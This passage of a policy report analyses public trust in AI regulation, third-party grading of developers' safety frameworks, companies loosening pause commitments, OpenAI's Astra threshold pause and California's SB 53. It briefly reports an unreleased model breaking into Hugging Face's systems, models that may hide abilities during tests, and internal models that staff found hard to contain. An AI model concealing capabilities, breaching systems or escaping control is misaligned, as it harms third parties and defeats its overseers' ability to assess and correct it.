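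Part of the problem is doubt about competence. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviewed surveys from around the world and concluded that people support regulation but trust neither companies nor governments to handle it well on their own. In one 2023 survey, 63% of Americans and 66% of Britons said that government regulators did not understand new technologies well enough to regulate them. In another, from May 2023, 18% of UK adults were confident that technology companies would develop AI responsibly, and 68% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate it.

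A person can consistently hold all these views. Voters can remove a government and courts can overrule it, but almost nobody outside a company can overrule its board. Someone might therefore want ministers to have the final word and still expect them to make mistakes. An evaluator outside both the company and the government may also appeal to that person, which would help explain why independent experts do so well in the Gallup and Anthropic surveys. The phrase "independent experts" is also flattering, and neither survey asked people to choose between actual organisations or say who would pay them.

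Verasight's June 2026 survey asked about a named organisation, Anthropic, during its public dispute with the US government over a new model. The survey asked respondents whom they "trust more to determine whether the model is safe". The government got 30% and Anthropic 14%. The remaining 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

Verasight's headline was that Americans trust the government twice as much as Anthropic, which is correct, but fewer than half of respondents chose either one. The gap was widest among Republicans, whose party held the presidency, with 38% trusting the government and 9% Anthropic. Verasight says Democrats also leaned towards the government, despite the administration's outspoken part in the dispute. Some of these answers surely reflect opinions of the president or the company more than judgments about who is better at testing models.

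Respondents were more decided about who should win such disputes in general. Of those surveyed, 49% said the government should normally have the final say, 15% said AI companies should, and 35% were unsure. The government was favoured by 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans, so support must have been lower among everyone else.

Distrust of companies extends to their proposals for regulating themselves. When Verasight asked about the rules that AI companies had suggested for their industry, 43% of respondents thought the companies had designed them mainly to benefit themselves, 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, 15% saw both motives equally, and 33% did not know. Many people will therefore read even a developer's sincere request for outside oversight as a way of blocking competitors.

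### Company standards against government standards

Surveys that let people endorse everything cannot show what they would choose if they had to give something up. The AI Policy Institute, an American research and polling group, made 1,007 likely voters choose on a question very close to that of self-set thresholds, in a survey on 10 and 11 June 2026 (*AI Toplines*, 2026). Respondents first read the arguments that AI companies understand the technology best and that the risks could affect the public and national security. They then chose either to have companies develop their own safety standards and evaluate whether they were meeting them, or to have the federal government set clear standards for the most advanced models and do the evaluating.

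Voters preferred government-led standards by 62% to 24%, with 14% unsure. Democrats chose them by 67% to 23%, Republicans by 61% to 25% and independents by 57% to 25%. In related questions, voters preferred required government review before release to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and a formal review process to light-touch oversight by 68% to 20%. The introduction to the last question mentioned how new drugs are reviewed, which probably raised support for formal review.

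Set beside the questions about trust, these results show a pattern. The table compares how companies and government fared in four US questions.

| What respondents decided | Companies | Government | Government's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom they trust to make decisions about AI (Anthropic, late 2025) | 15% | 20% | 5 points |
| Whether Anthropic or the government is better trusted to judge a model (Verasight, June 2026) | 14% | 30% | 16 points |
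| Who should have the final say in safety disputes (Verasight, June 2026) | 15% | 49% | 34 points |
| Who should set safety standards and check them (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | 24% | 62% | 38 points |

Support for the companies stays between 14% and 24%, while support for the government triples as the questions move from trust towards authority. The samples and formats differ, and respondents to Anthropic's question were rating several institutions, so the exact gaps are only a rough guide. But the two middle rows come from the same respondents in one survey. The share who would give the government the last word in general was 19 percentage points higher than the share who trusted it to be right about one particular model. Some of that difference comes from the specific case, which many respondents had not followed.

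Each option in the AI Policy Institute's question combines setting the standard with judging whether a company has met it, which greatly limits what the answers can show about thresholds. A voter who wanted developers' own thresholds with an outside adequacy assessment could not choose that, nor could one who wanted government thresholds and private testers. The 62% shows that most voters prefer full government control to full company control, but the question omits nearly all the arrangements that reformers are now discussing.

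Other pairings from the same survey show how strongly the options offered can affect the answer. Voters preferred a temporary ban on building more powerful AI systems to no regulation by 63% to 17%. When the alternative was mandatory safety measures, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the safety measures. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reasonably interprets the first result as a rejection of having no rules more than a demand for a ban. The same caution should apply to the 62% for government-led standards. Some of those voters may have been rejecting self-assessment by companies, and might have been just as happy with an independent body.

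The institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways and found support between 59% and 78%. Support was lowest for government testing of models for national-security risks, which voters backed by 59% to 23% in a question that also gave critics' arguments, including that it could give the government too much influence over private companies. A week later, Verasight found 89% support for independent review, though the two pollsters asked about different measures in different ways. Around 60% to 70% seems a better estimate than 89% of how many Americans still want mandatory outside review after hearing an argument against it.

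### More than two institutions

When people choose from a longer list of options, a majority no longer picks government. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 through a panel run by the research organisation RAND. Of these, 48% gave the highest rating to the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems, and 78% rated it 6 out of 10 or higher.

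Respondents then chose whom they would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, and "none of the above." The most common answer was "none of the above." More than half of those who chose a substantive option picked one of the two partnerships. Private firms and the US government each had moderate support.

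Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as giving no opinion. That may be right for many respondents, but the question was about trust, and some may have meant that they trusted none of the options. The abstract names the two partnerships as the preferred forms of governance but does not mention that more people chose "none of the above" than chose either partnership.

Their regression gives a better idea of who wants what. It estimates the odds that a person picks institution *j* instead of "none of the above", where *M* is the person's rating of the importance of monitoring:

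ln(P*j* / P*none*) = a*j* + b*j* × M + terms for other attitudes, age, income and sex

For a multinational partnership, *b* is 0.208, so each extra point on the scale multiplies the odds of choosing it by e^0.208, or 1.23. Somebody who rates monitoring at 10 has 2.3 times the odds of somebody who rates it at 6. The same four-point difference multiplies the odds of choosing the US government by about 1.6. For private firms, *b* is −0.097, and the four-point difference lowers the odds by about a third. So the people who care most about oversight are the least inclined to leave AI to companies, and they lean towards international bodies more than towards the US government. This correlation among attitudes doesn't show that convincing someone of the need for monitoring would change whom they trust.

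A more serious difficulty is that managing and operating an AI system is a different job from setting its safety threshold. Sargent and colleagues asked about managing and operating because they thought people would find this easier than a question about the design of governance. But a respondent could easily want a private firm to run a model under limits set by someone else, much as airlines fly aircraft under rules they did not write.

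Just Capital, a nonprofit that surveys the public about corporate behaviour, asked more directly who should monitor AI safety. It surveyed 1,000 US adults online on 18 August 2026 and found no consensus. In *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, it reports that 23% chose a federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration, the most popular option. Another 18% chose an industry coalition of AI leaders, 13% an international board of industry experts, and 11% an association of industry leaders overseen by Congress. One in five were not sure. Just Capital attributes the 23% to daily AI users, but it also says that 29% of daily users chose the industry coalition, so the 23% almost certainly refers to all adults. The three industry options total 42%, which shows how much the top choice depends on how the pollster divides the options. Just Capital did not use a probability sample, so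 it gives no margin of error.

A conjoint experiment avoids some of these problems. Researchers show each respondent pairs of invented policy packages, vary the features at random, and ask which package the respondent prefers. From many such choices, they can estimate how much each feature raises or lowers a package's appeal. Respondents cannot approve of everything, and they never have to state a view on any single feature. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran such an experiment in December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents generally preferred public governance to private self-regulation, safety to innovation, and international to national approaches, though how strongly varied between countries.

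This is probably the best evidence that the dislike of self-regulation does not come only from loaded questions or American politics. But it concerned AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. People have some experience of employers and the police, so they may judge an AI system used by either quite differently from how they would judge how much help a model should be allowed to give with a pathogen.

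### Sponsors and knowledge

Most of these surveys come from organisations with a stake in the answer. The AI Policy Institute wrote and ran its own questionnaire on an opt-in online panel, although it says YouGov got similar results when it repeated some of the questions in 2023. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which campaigns for binding rules, released its December 2025 poll one day after the British technology minister effectively ruled out a general AI bill for the foreseeable future (Hersey, 2025, *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates*). Within days, Parker (2025) used the Institute's research in *Great public expectations* to argue that AI should be "safe before sale". Fathom, an American group whose stated mission is to build a governance architecture for AI, writes in its survey report *AI Governance* that the findings put "empirical weight" behind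 a call for such frameworks.

As a developer, Anthropic has no obvious reason to want a finding that only 15% of people trust developers, which makes the number more believable. But the survey also supports policies that Anthropic proposes and cites in the same announcement: mandatory independent testing and a government power to block or recall dangerous deployments.

A survey's sponsor can influence the result by choosing the questions, the options listed and the arguments quoted. These choices are unlikely to account for the whole finding that people dislike company self-regulation, since a polling firm, a developer, a think tank and two academics all found it. But they could easily explain a 20-point difference in support for the alternative.

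Respondents' lack of knowledge is harder to correct for. When Gallup repeated its survey in June 2026 with 3,152 adults, 68% called themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% a year earlier (*SCSP American Priorities for AI*, 2026). Trust in the technology hardly changed. But people can know how to use a chatbot without knowing whether a model should count as able to replace a weapons expert. The 56% who declined to choose between Anthropic and the government probably gave the most sensible answer available, and a similar share might decline if a pollster explained two rival biology thresholds and let them choose neither.

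Heavy users offer a rough test of whether people would change their minds if they knew more about AI. About 6% of Anthropic's respondents used AI every day both at work and in private. They trusted every institution more than other people did, including AI companies, yet 74% of them wanted the government involved, compared with 71% of all respondents. Just Capital's daily users were more supportive of industry-led monitoring than the public as a whole, but also more likely to favor slowing development so that each release could be evaluated more carefully (78% to 72%). People with more experience of AI seem to trust companies more but want oversight no less. Experience may not be the cause, because these users tend to be young and employed, and Anthropic's are disproportionately male.

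### Whether a seal of approval raises trust

Many people predict that outside checks would make them trust AI more. In the Just Capital survey, 55% said that a slowdown for more careful evaluation would increase their trust in AI models. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's first survey, 72% said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI. The Institute warned in *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* that a lack of public trust would be the greatest barrier to the technology's benefits. But people are not very good at predicting their own reactions, and an experiment can show whether a certificate actually increases trust.

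In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 online participants to imagine investing inherited money through their bank. One group read about a robo-advisor, an AI system that invests on a customer's behalf, with no information about its quality. A second group learned that a reliable agency had certified the system's processes as unbiased. A third learned that a mathematical proof guaranteed that the system would take their investment preferences into account. A comparison group had a certified human adviser. Participants said how much money they would hand over and rated their trust in the adviser.

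Tausch and colleagues expected trust to rise from the unchecked system to the certified one, and again to the one with the proof. The level of assurance had almost no effect on trust or any other outcome, except how well people felt they understood the adviser. The group with the proof invested more at the median, but the researchers call this difference descriptive, and the abstract gives medians of €65,000 and €50,000 for people who supposedly had €10,000 to invest. It would be unwise to draw conclusions from this difference.

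Tausch and colleagues cite earlier experiments with mixed results. A 2008 study of labels and a 2024 study of AI certification found no effect on trust, while a 2016 study of online shops found that a seal raised it. They also cite a survey in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisors called professional designations very important when choosing an adviser. The contrast between that figure and the experiment is a reason for caution about the 89% who support independent review, because people may sincerely want a check to exist and then take little notice of its result.

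The findings may be mixed because a label raises trust in something people regard with suspicion but adds nothing once they already trust it enough. If so, an outside audit might raise trust in AI companies, which start from very low trust, more than a certificate did for an imaginary bank's investment software. This is a guess, because none of these experiments involved a frontier model, a capability threshold or a danger to anyone besides the user. For a simple, direct test, researchers could describe the same model to everyone and randomly vary whether the developer, an auditor it had paid or a government laboratory had found it below a threshold.

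An experiment could also usefully vary who chose the auditor. In the interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of labels that summarise an AI system's properties, participants liked certification by an unbiased third party best and had mixed feelings about companies certifying themselves. One wanted "something centralized" so that not everyone could invent a label. Others worried that the technical detail would overwhelm ordinary users or that they would not care about it. An audit report on a biology threshold would be far more technical than these labels, so most people would probably see only a single line about it in the news and be unable to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

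Tausch and colleagues found that learning whether the investment had made or lost money substantially changed participants' trust in the adviser, much more than any certificate or proof had. The public rarely gets such feedback about a threshold, because careful and careless verdicts look alike until something goes wrong.

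## How developers' own thresholds have held up

Several groups of researchers have closely read and graded developers' safety frameworks. They found that most of the promises are vague and that some of the largest developers have loosened theirs. However, in August 2026 OpenAI paused expensive work because one of its models might have crossed a threshold that the company had set for itself.

### What close readers found

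The most detailed assessment comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. Each framework gets one of seven marks between 0% and 100% on each criterion. A mark of 0% means the company never mentions the matter, 25% means it gives sparse detail, and 75% means only minor gaps remain. A company that "may consider" a step scores lower than one that commits to taking it.

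The researchers weighted the criteria by how important they judged each one to be. They then combined them into four scores, for identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (that is, reducing them) and governing the whole process. These four count equally:

overall score = (identification + analysis + treatment + governance) / 4

Anthropic's score is the average of 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%, or 34%, the highest of the twelve companies. OpenAI scored 33%, the median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that adopted the best provision from the twelve frameworks for each criterion would score 54%. Most companies could therefore have promised far more by copying existing provisions, though even the best provisions combined would fall well short of SaferAI's ideal.

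Companies did especially badly at defining their risk tolerance, or how much risk they would accept, and all scored below 25%. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI names more than one hundred deaths or over a billion dollars in damage. But neither company says how likely such harm would have to be for it to hold back a model, so either could accept a 1% or a 10% chance and still follow its framework.

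No company documents how it chose the level of risk it accepts, and almost all scored zero for seeking outside guidance on it. Google DeepMind got 10% for mentioning research and information shared in industry forums. The companies had promised at Seoul to seek such input. Some may have consulted regulators privately, but readers can't tell from their frameworks.

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a more hostile review of five frameworks, found the same gap. Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligent AI. None of the frameworks included the level of risk the company would accept once its safeguards were in place, or a process for estimating probabilities. NASA, by contrast, often publishes both its estimate of the chance of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would stop.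 Collman and colleagues are not neutral, since they believe superintelligence would most likely end in disaster, but readers can check for themselves whether a framework includes a risk figure.

They also object that companies treat a test result as the upper limit of a model's ability, when it is only a lower limit. A model that scores below a threshold may still have the ability being tested, because the testers failed to draw it out or because the model hid it. Companies rarely state in their frameworks how often they expect to miss an ability in this way.

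METR's comparison of the same twelve companies looks more favourable because METR checked only whether each framework contains a given element. It found provisions on accountability in all twelve, whereas Stelling and colleagues scored seven of them zero on internal audit and eight zero on having an executive in charge of risk. Both findings can be right, since METR counted stated intentions while SaferAI required named people and procedures.

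METR and SaferAI sometimes disagree about the same passage. METR does not include xAI among the eight companies it credits with conditions for halting development. SaferAI gave xAI 50% on a very similar criterion, the joint highest mark, but noted that xAI had heavily hedged its promise, saying only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if it considers the risk unjustifiable. If two careful readers cannot agree on whether a company has promised to stop, the public is unlikely to be able to tell whether it kept that promise.

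Graders also choose their own criteria, and the choice affects the ranking. SaferAI took its criteria from a 2025 proposal that adapts risk management in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries to AI. The proposal and the study share an author. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that ranked third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and describe their benchmark as aspirational. The table shows how seven of the companies would fare if governance did not count.

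| Company | Overall score | Average of the other three scores, without governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% |
| G42 | 24% | 20% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 23% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |

In the right-hand column, OpenAI overtakes Anthropic, and G42 drops behind Meta and Google DeepMind. This is no reason to prefer that column, since governance is worth grading, but a gap of a few points between two companies is weak evidence of which is more careful. AI Lab Watch, another project that grades developers, looked at more than the frameworks and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI scored them almost level.

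A high score is also weaker evidence than a low one. A low score shows that outsiders have little to hold the company to, but a company could score well with thresholds set too high to catch a dangerous model, because Stelling and colleagues checked whether commitments were present and did not judge their quality. Companies can also make promises more easily when they are unlikely to have to keep them. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best mark went to a company outside the five leading developers, and the researchers suggest that such companies may face less pressure to act on what they write.

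### Promises that companies rewrote

Because developers can revise their frameworks, the history of revisions is better evidence of credibility than any single version.

OpenAI's trial framework of 2023 allowed it to release only models whose risk it rated medium or lower once safeguards were in place. In April 2025, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* added that if a rival released a high-risk system with weaker protection, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. OpenAI presented the clause as a response to changes among frontier developers.

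OpenAI's promise to announce an adjustment has some value, because OpenAI can't lower its safeguards silently without breaking that promise. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. The condition on overall risk also becomes easier to meet after a rival has released an unsafe model, since one more adds little to the existing danger. Anthropic used the same reasoning in the exit clause of its earlier policy. OpenAI's new provision drew criticism at the time (Fortune, 2025).

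*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary published soon after the revision, found the new version clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together. It still judged that the document "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI does not say how sure it must be that its safeguards work. The revision also dropped a programme for finding kinds of risk that nobody had yet listed. The rules for the highest level, Critical, remained strict. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model with Critical abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards.

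Anthropic weakened its commitments in several steps. Under its original policy, its system of safety levels required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer). It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. By March 2025 Anthropic had dropped the financial promise, as Collman and colleagues noted, but kept the duty to pause.

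Two months later Anthropic narrowed its standard for protecting models against theft. The earlier version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a foreign state had compromised, while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it took effect in the same month the company first deployed models with its stricter safeguards. An outsider could reasonably suspect that Anthropic had fitted the standard to what it could deliver in time.

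Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026, replaced the automatic duty to pause with one that applies only if Anthropic's leaders decide both that the company is ahead in the AI race and that the danger has become material. Anthropic now also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and Risk Reports on its deployed models, with provisions for outside review. Semafor describes the new policy as a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, which adds nothing to its promise because every company has that freedom.

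Anthropic explained this change by saying that it had hoped the industry would reach a consensus on the risks, which had not happened. It argued that if one company stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to a post quoted in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026). It also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

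The argument is serious, and the models of racing companies discussed earlier support it. It was also foreseeable. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety commitments that cut into their returns, however sincere a company's founders were.

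The thresholds were also becoming harder to apply. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was getting more difficult and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". Model Republic reports that Holden Karnofsky says the company was under real pressure but does not think it made unreasonable decisions as a result. He works at Anthropic, so his view carries limited weight with anyone who already doubts the company.

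Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow these policies closely concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some decided that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. If that view spreads, Anthropic's revision will have made rivals' promises less credible as well as its own.

Not every revision has weakened the policy. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from Anthropic's board, has been able to request outside review of a Risk Report. It can also approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer, which makes it harder for managers to pick a friendly one.

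Google DeepMind changed more of its wording and gave less explanation for the changes. Stelling and colleagues compared version 2.0 of its framework with version 3.0, which followed later in 2025. Version 2.0 set a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI development, such as by doubling the 2020–2024 rate, while version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". Google DeepMind also merged two cyber thresholds that had contained numerical benchmarks. It replaced the names of three internal councils that might review decisions with a reference to an "appropriate governance function". It also now allows comparisons with competitors' risks when it decides whether to deploy a model.

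Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. Google DeepMind may have learned that its old benchmarks were poor, but without a published explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether it was correcting them or lowering its standards. At about the same time, the company broadened its framework to cover manipulation and models that work against their operators, though it is now less exact about when it would act on the dangers it tracks.

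The most troubling case is xAI's, which has had less attention. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, without the report on test results that it had promised. In August it published the final framework without those thresholds. In the draft, xAI had also promised to have outsiders test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency. In the final version it only "may" do these things. The draft was not yet binding, so xAI broke no formal rule by exceeding its thresholds, but the sequence is what one would expect if xAI removed them because Grok 4 had exceeded them.

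### The review that NPR reported

On 7 July 2026 an NPR station carried WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), a short item about the fourth edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index is a third-party review by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI.

Seven academics and advocates graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Most of the evidence came from public documents. The Institute also sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. Each reviewer graded only the areas they knew and could weigh the indicators freely. The Institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

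| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

News coverage focused on the Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. In its summary, the institute attributes to its reviewers the view that this has "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but in the detailed results the remark comes from one reviewer, who was speaking of Anthropic. The point about OpenAI's clause on competitors also came from a single reviewer, as did the view that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled its earlier pause commitments.

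The index is therefore a set of expert opinions about documents, not a measurement. Anyone can check the opinions on Anthropic and OpenAI against the texts, which support them. The Institute gives less detail about Meta. WBUR's statement that companies "quietly backed away" describes Google DeepMind better than Anthropic, which announced its change and argued for it in public.

The index is only partly independent of SaferAI's study. The Institute's own panel did the grading, but the Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also shared its underlying evidence. Both groups found that Anthropic and OpenAI have the strongest frameworks and that almost no developer states thresholds in numbers. This agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

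Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the Institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several members of its review panel share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, replied that the index penalises companies that publish their models for others to adapt. It argued that customers can add the controls they need, and that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. Its point about who should decide is fair, but it does not explain why Mistral has yet to publish the framework it promised at Seoul.

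### When a threshold stopped work

The strongest evidence in favour of self-set thresholds came a month after the index. One version of OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity describes a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached this threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates the decision to the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. OpenAI had found only that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026) reported that the company was pausing work and slowing the model down.

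Eleven days later, OpenAI gave more detail. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts, and was keeping its largest planned run of this kind on hold. Many research jobs involving Astra or cybersecurity would stay paused until they met a tougher security standard. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold and required stronger safeguards. Astra later went on general release.

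Despite its uncertainty, OpenAI reached an unwelcome conclusion about its own product, told the public within a day and accepted a costly delay. This ought to persuade a sceptic, because a company that used its threshold only for show could easily have cited the uncertainty as an excuse to wait for more tests.

But another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, but it is hard to separate the threshold's effect from that of the embarrassment. It is also unclear whether the pauses amounted to the halt in development that the framework requires. OpenAI stopped some of the work, and outsiders cannot tell from the announcements whether it had already specified adequate safeguards for the rest.

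OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the framework, just as its models were reaching the highest level. Much of the document dated from 2023, so there was reason to update it, and Axios reports that the company described its changes as a tightening. Still, developers learn most about what a threshold will require of them when they are about to cross it, which is also when they have the strongest reason to soften it. The new version can be judged by whether a model like Astra would still meet its Critical definition.

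Anthropic's thresholds have also led it to act before it was sure a model had crossed them. For example, it applied biology safeguards when it could not rule out that a model had reached CB-1. When its tests for automated research became too subjective, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for each clearly more capable model. It published the first report under that promise, on Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026.

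Anthropic also restricted access to its Mythos model, which had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The Future of Life Institute cites Mythos as an example of a model that a company judged too consequential to release without robust restriction. Astra is the clearer case, though, because a company can hold back a model on general judgment, without any written threshold. In both cases the company later released a version with stronger safeguards to the public, which is how most frameworks are meant to work. These cases show that a self-set threshold can delay a release, but not that it would make a developer give up a valuable model permanently.

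### What insiders and critics say

Employees see evidence that graders cannot, including unpublished tests. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to issue 81 of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The same issue quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Speaking for himself, he put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk. The two men's views may be closer than they seem, because a developer can judge each model correctly and still be on course to build one that it cannot control.

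David Robinson's departure from OpenAI is more directly relevant to thresholds. He had led the writing of the company's safety reports, which describe publicly how its models did in tests. He had left by early October, calling OpenAI's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* in Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. The Astra pause two months earlier supports that reply. However, a company with a poor culture can still make a good decision when the danger is obvious, and Robinson was in a position to see the less obvious cases.

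Two resignations are weak evidence of what staff think at companies with thousands of employees, especially since people who leave in protest are rarely typical. But Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, the companies had found it hard to contain or control models far more powerful than their public ones. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Axios gave no count, so outsiders cannot tell what share of staff had lost confidence.

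A week earlier, on 18 November, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitment to pause. The Center helped write one of the virology tests that Anthropic uses, so it has some knowledge of the company's methods. The Next Web reported the statement in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. Signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

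The list is strikingly broad, running from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. But the signatures measure opinion, and the organisers' evidence about thresholds is the same revision that the graders had already criticised. Anthropic also does better than its competitors in both SaferAI's study and the Institute's index. The critics could still be right, since the best of nine companies may not be good enough.

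In reply to the Axios report, OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Thresholds that apply mainly at release can take effect too late, since the danger from a model that is hard to control begins when the company's own staff start to use it. OpenAI's Critical level does require safeguards during development, but its High level mostly concerns release. The Future of Life Institute found that one OpenAI model was used broadly inside the company for a period before outsiders finished testing it.

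## What laws in force leave to the developer

Until 2026, an American developer that broke its own safety framework risked little besides its reputation. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that let the state fine a large developer for such a breach, and the European Union can fine providers of the most advanced models for failing to manage severe risks. The Californian and European rules already apply. New York's take effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's main duties take effect on 1 January 2028.

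These laws are evidence that officials rely on developers to set their own thresholds. In each law, lawmakers decided which models to cover but mostly left developers to define how capable a model must be before it is too dangerous to release without further safeguards.

### California makes the framework a legal duty

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before.

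*California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, places its duties concerning thresholds on large frontier developers. A large frontier developer is a company that trains a frontier model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning.

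Such a company must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk. The legislature did not set a level for these thresholds, name a test or assign an agency to approve them. The company must also describe its approach to using outside assessors and state how far they were involved with each new model, but it does not have to hire any.

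In SB 53, the legislature defined a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. This threshold is much lower than the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's 2025 definition of severe harm, so a company subject to SB 53 can't limit its framework to disasters on that larger scale. But the law covers any "foreseeable and material" risk of such a catastrophe without specifying a probability. The developer still decides which abilities create that risk and how much of it is acceptable once safeguards are in place.

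Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. The fine can be added to the earlier inequality for when self-interest keeps a developer to its promise. If F is the fine, the developer keeps its promise when

d × (R + F) > G

where d is the chance that outsiders notice a breach, R the cost to the company's reputation and G the gain from releasing the model. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue. For a company with $10 billion, it is 0.01%. A fine of that size would rarely change a decision about a valuable model, unless the attorney general could prove a great many violations.

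SB 53 probably does more by raising d. It protects employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger or a breach of the law. It also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of the risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. The public cannot see these summaries, but the state will learn about models that a company is using and has not released.

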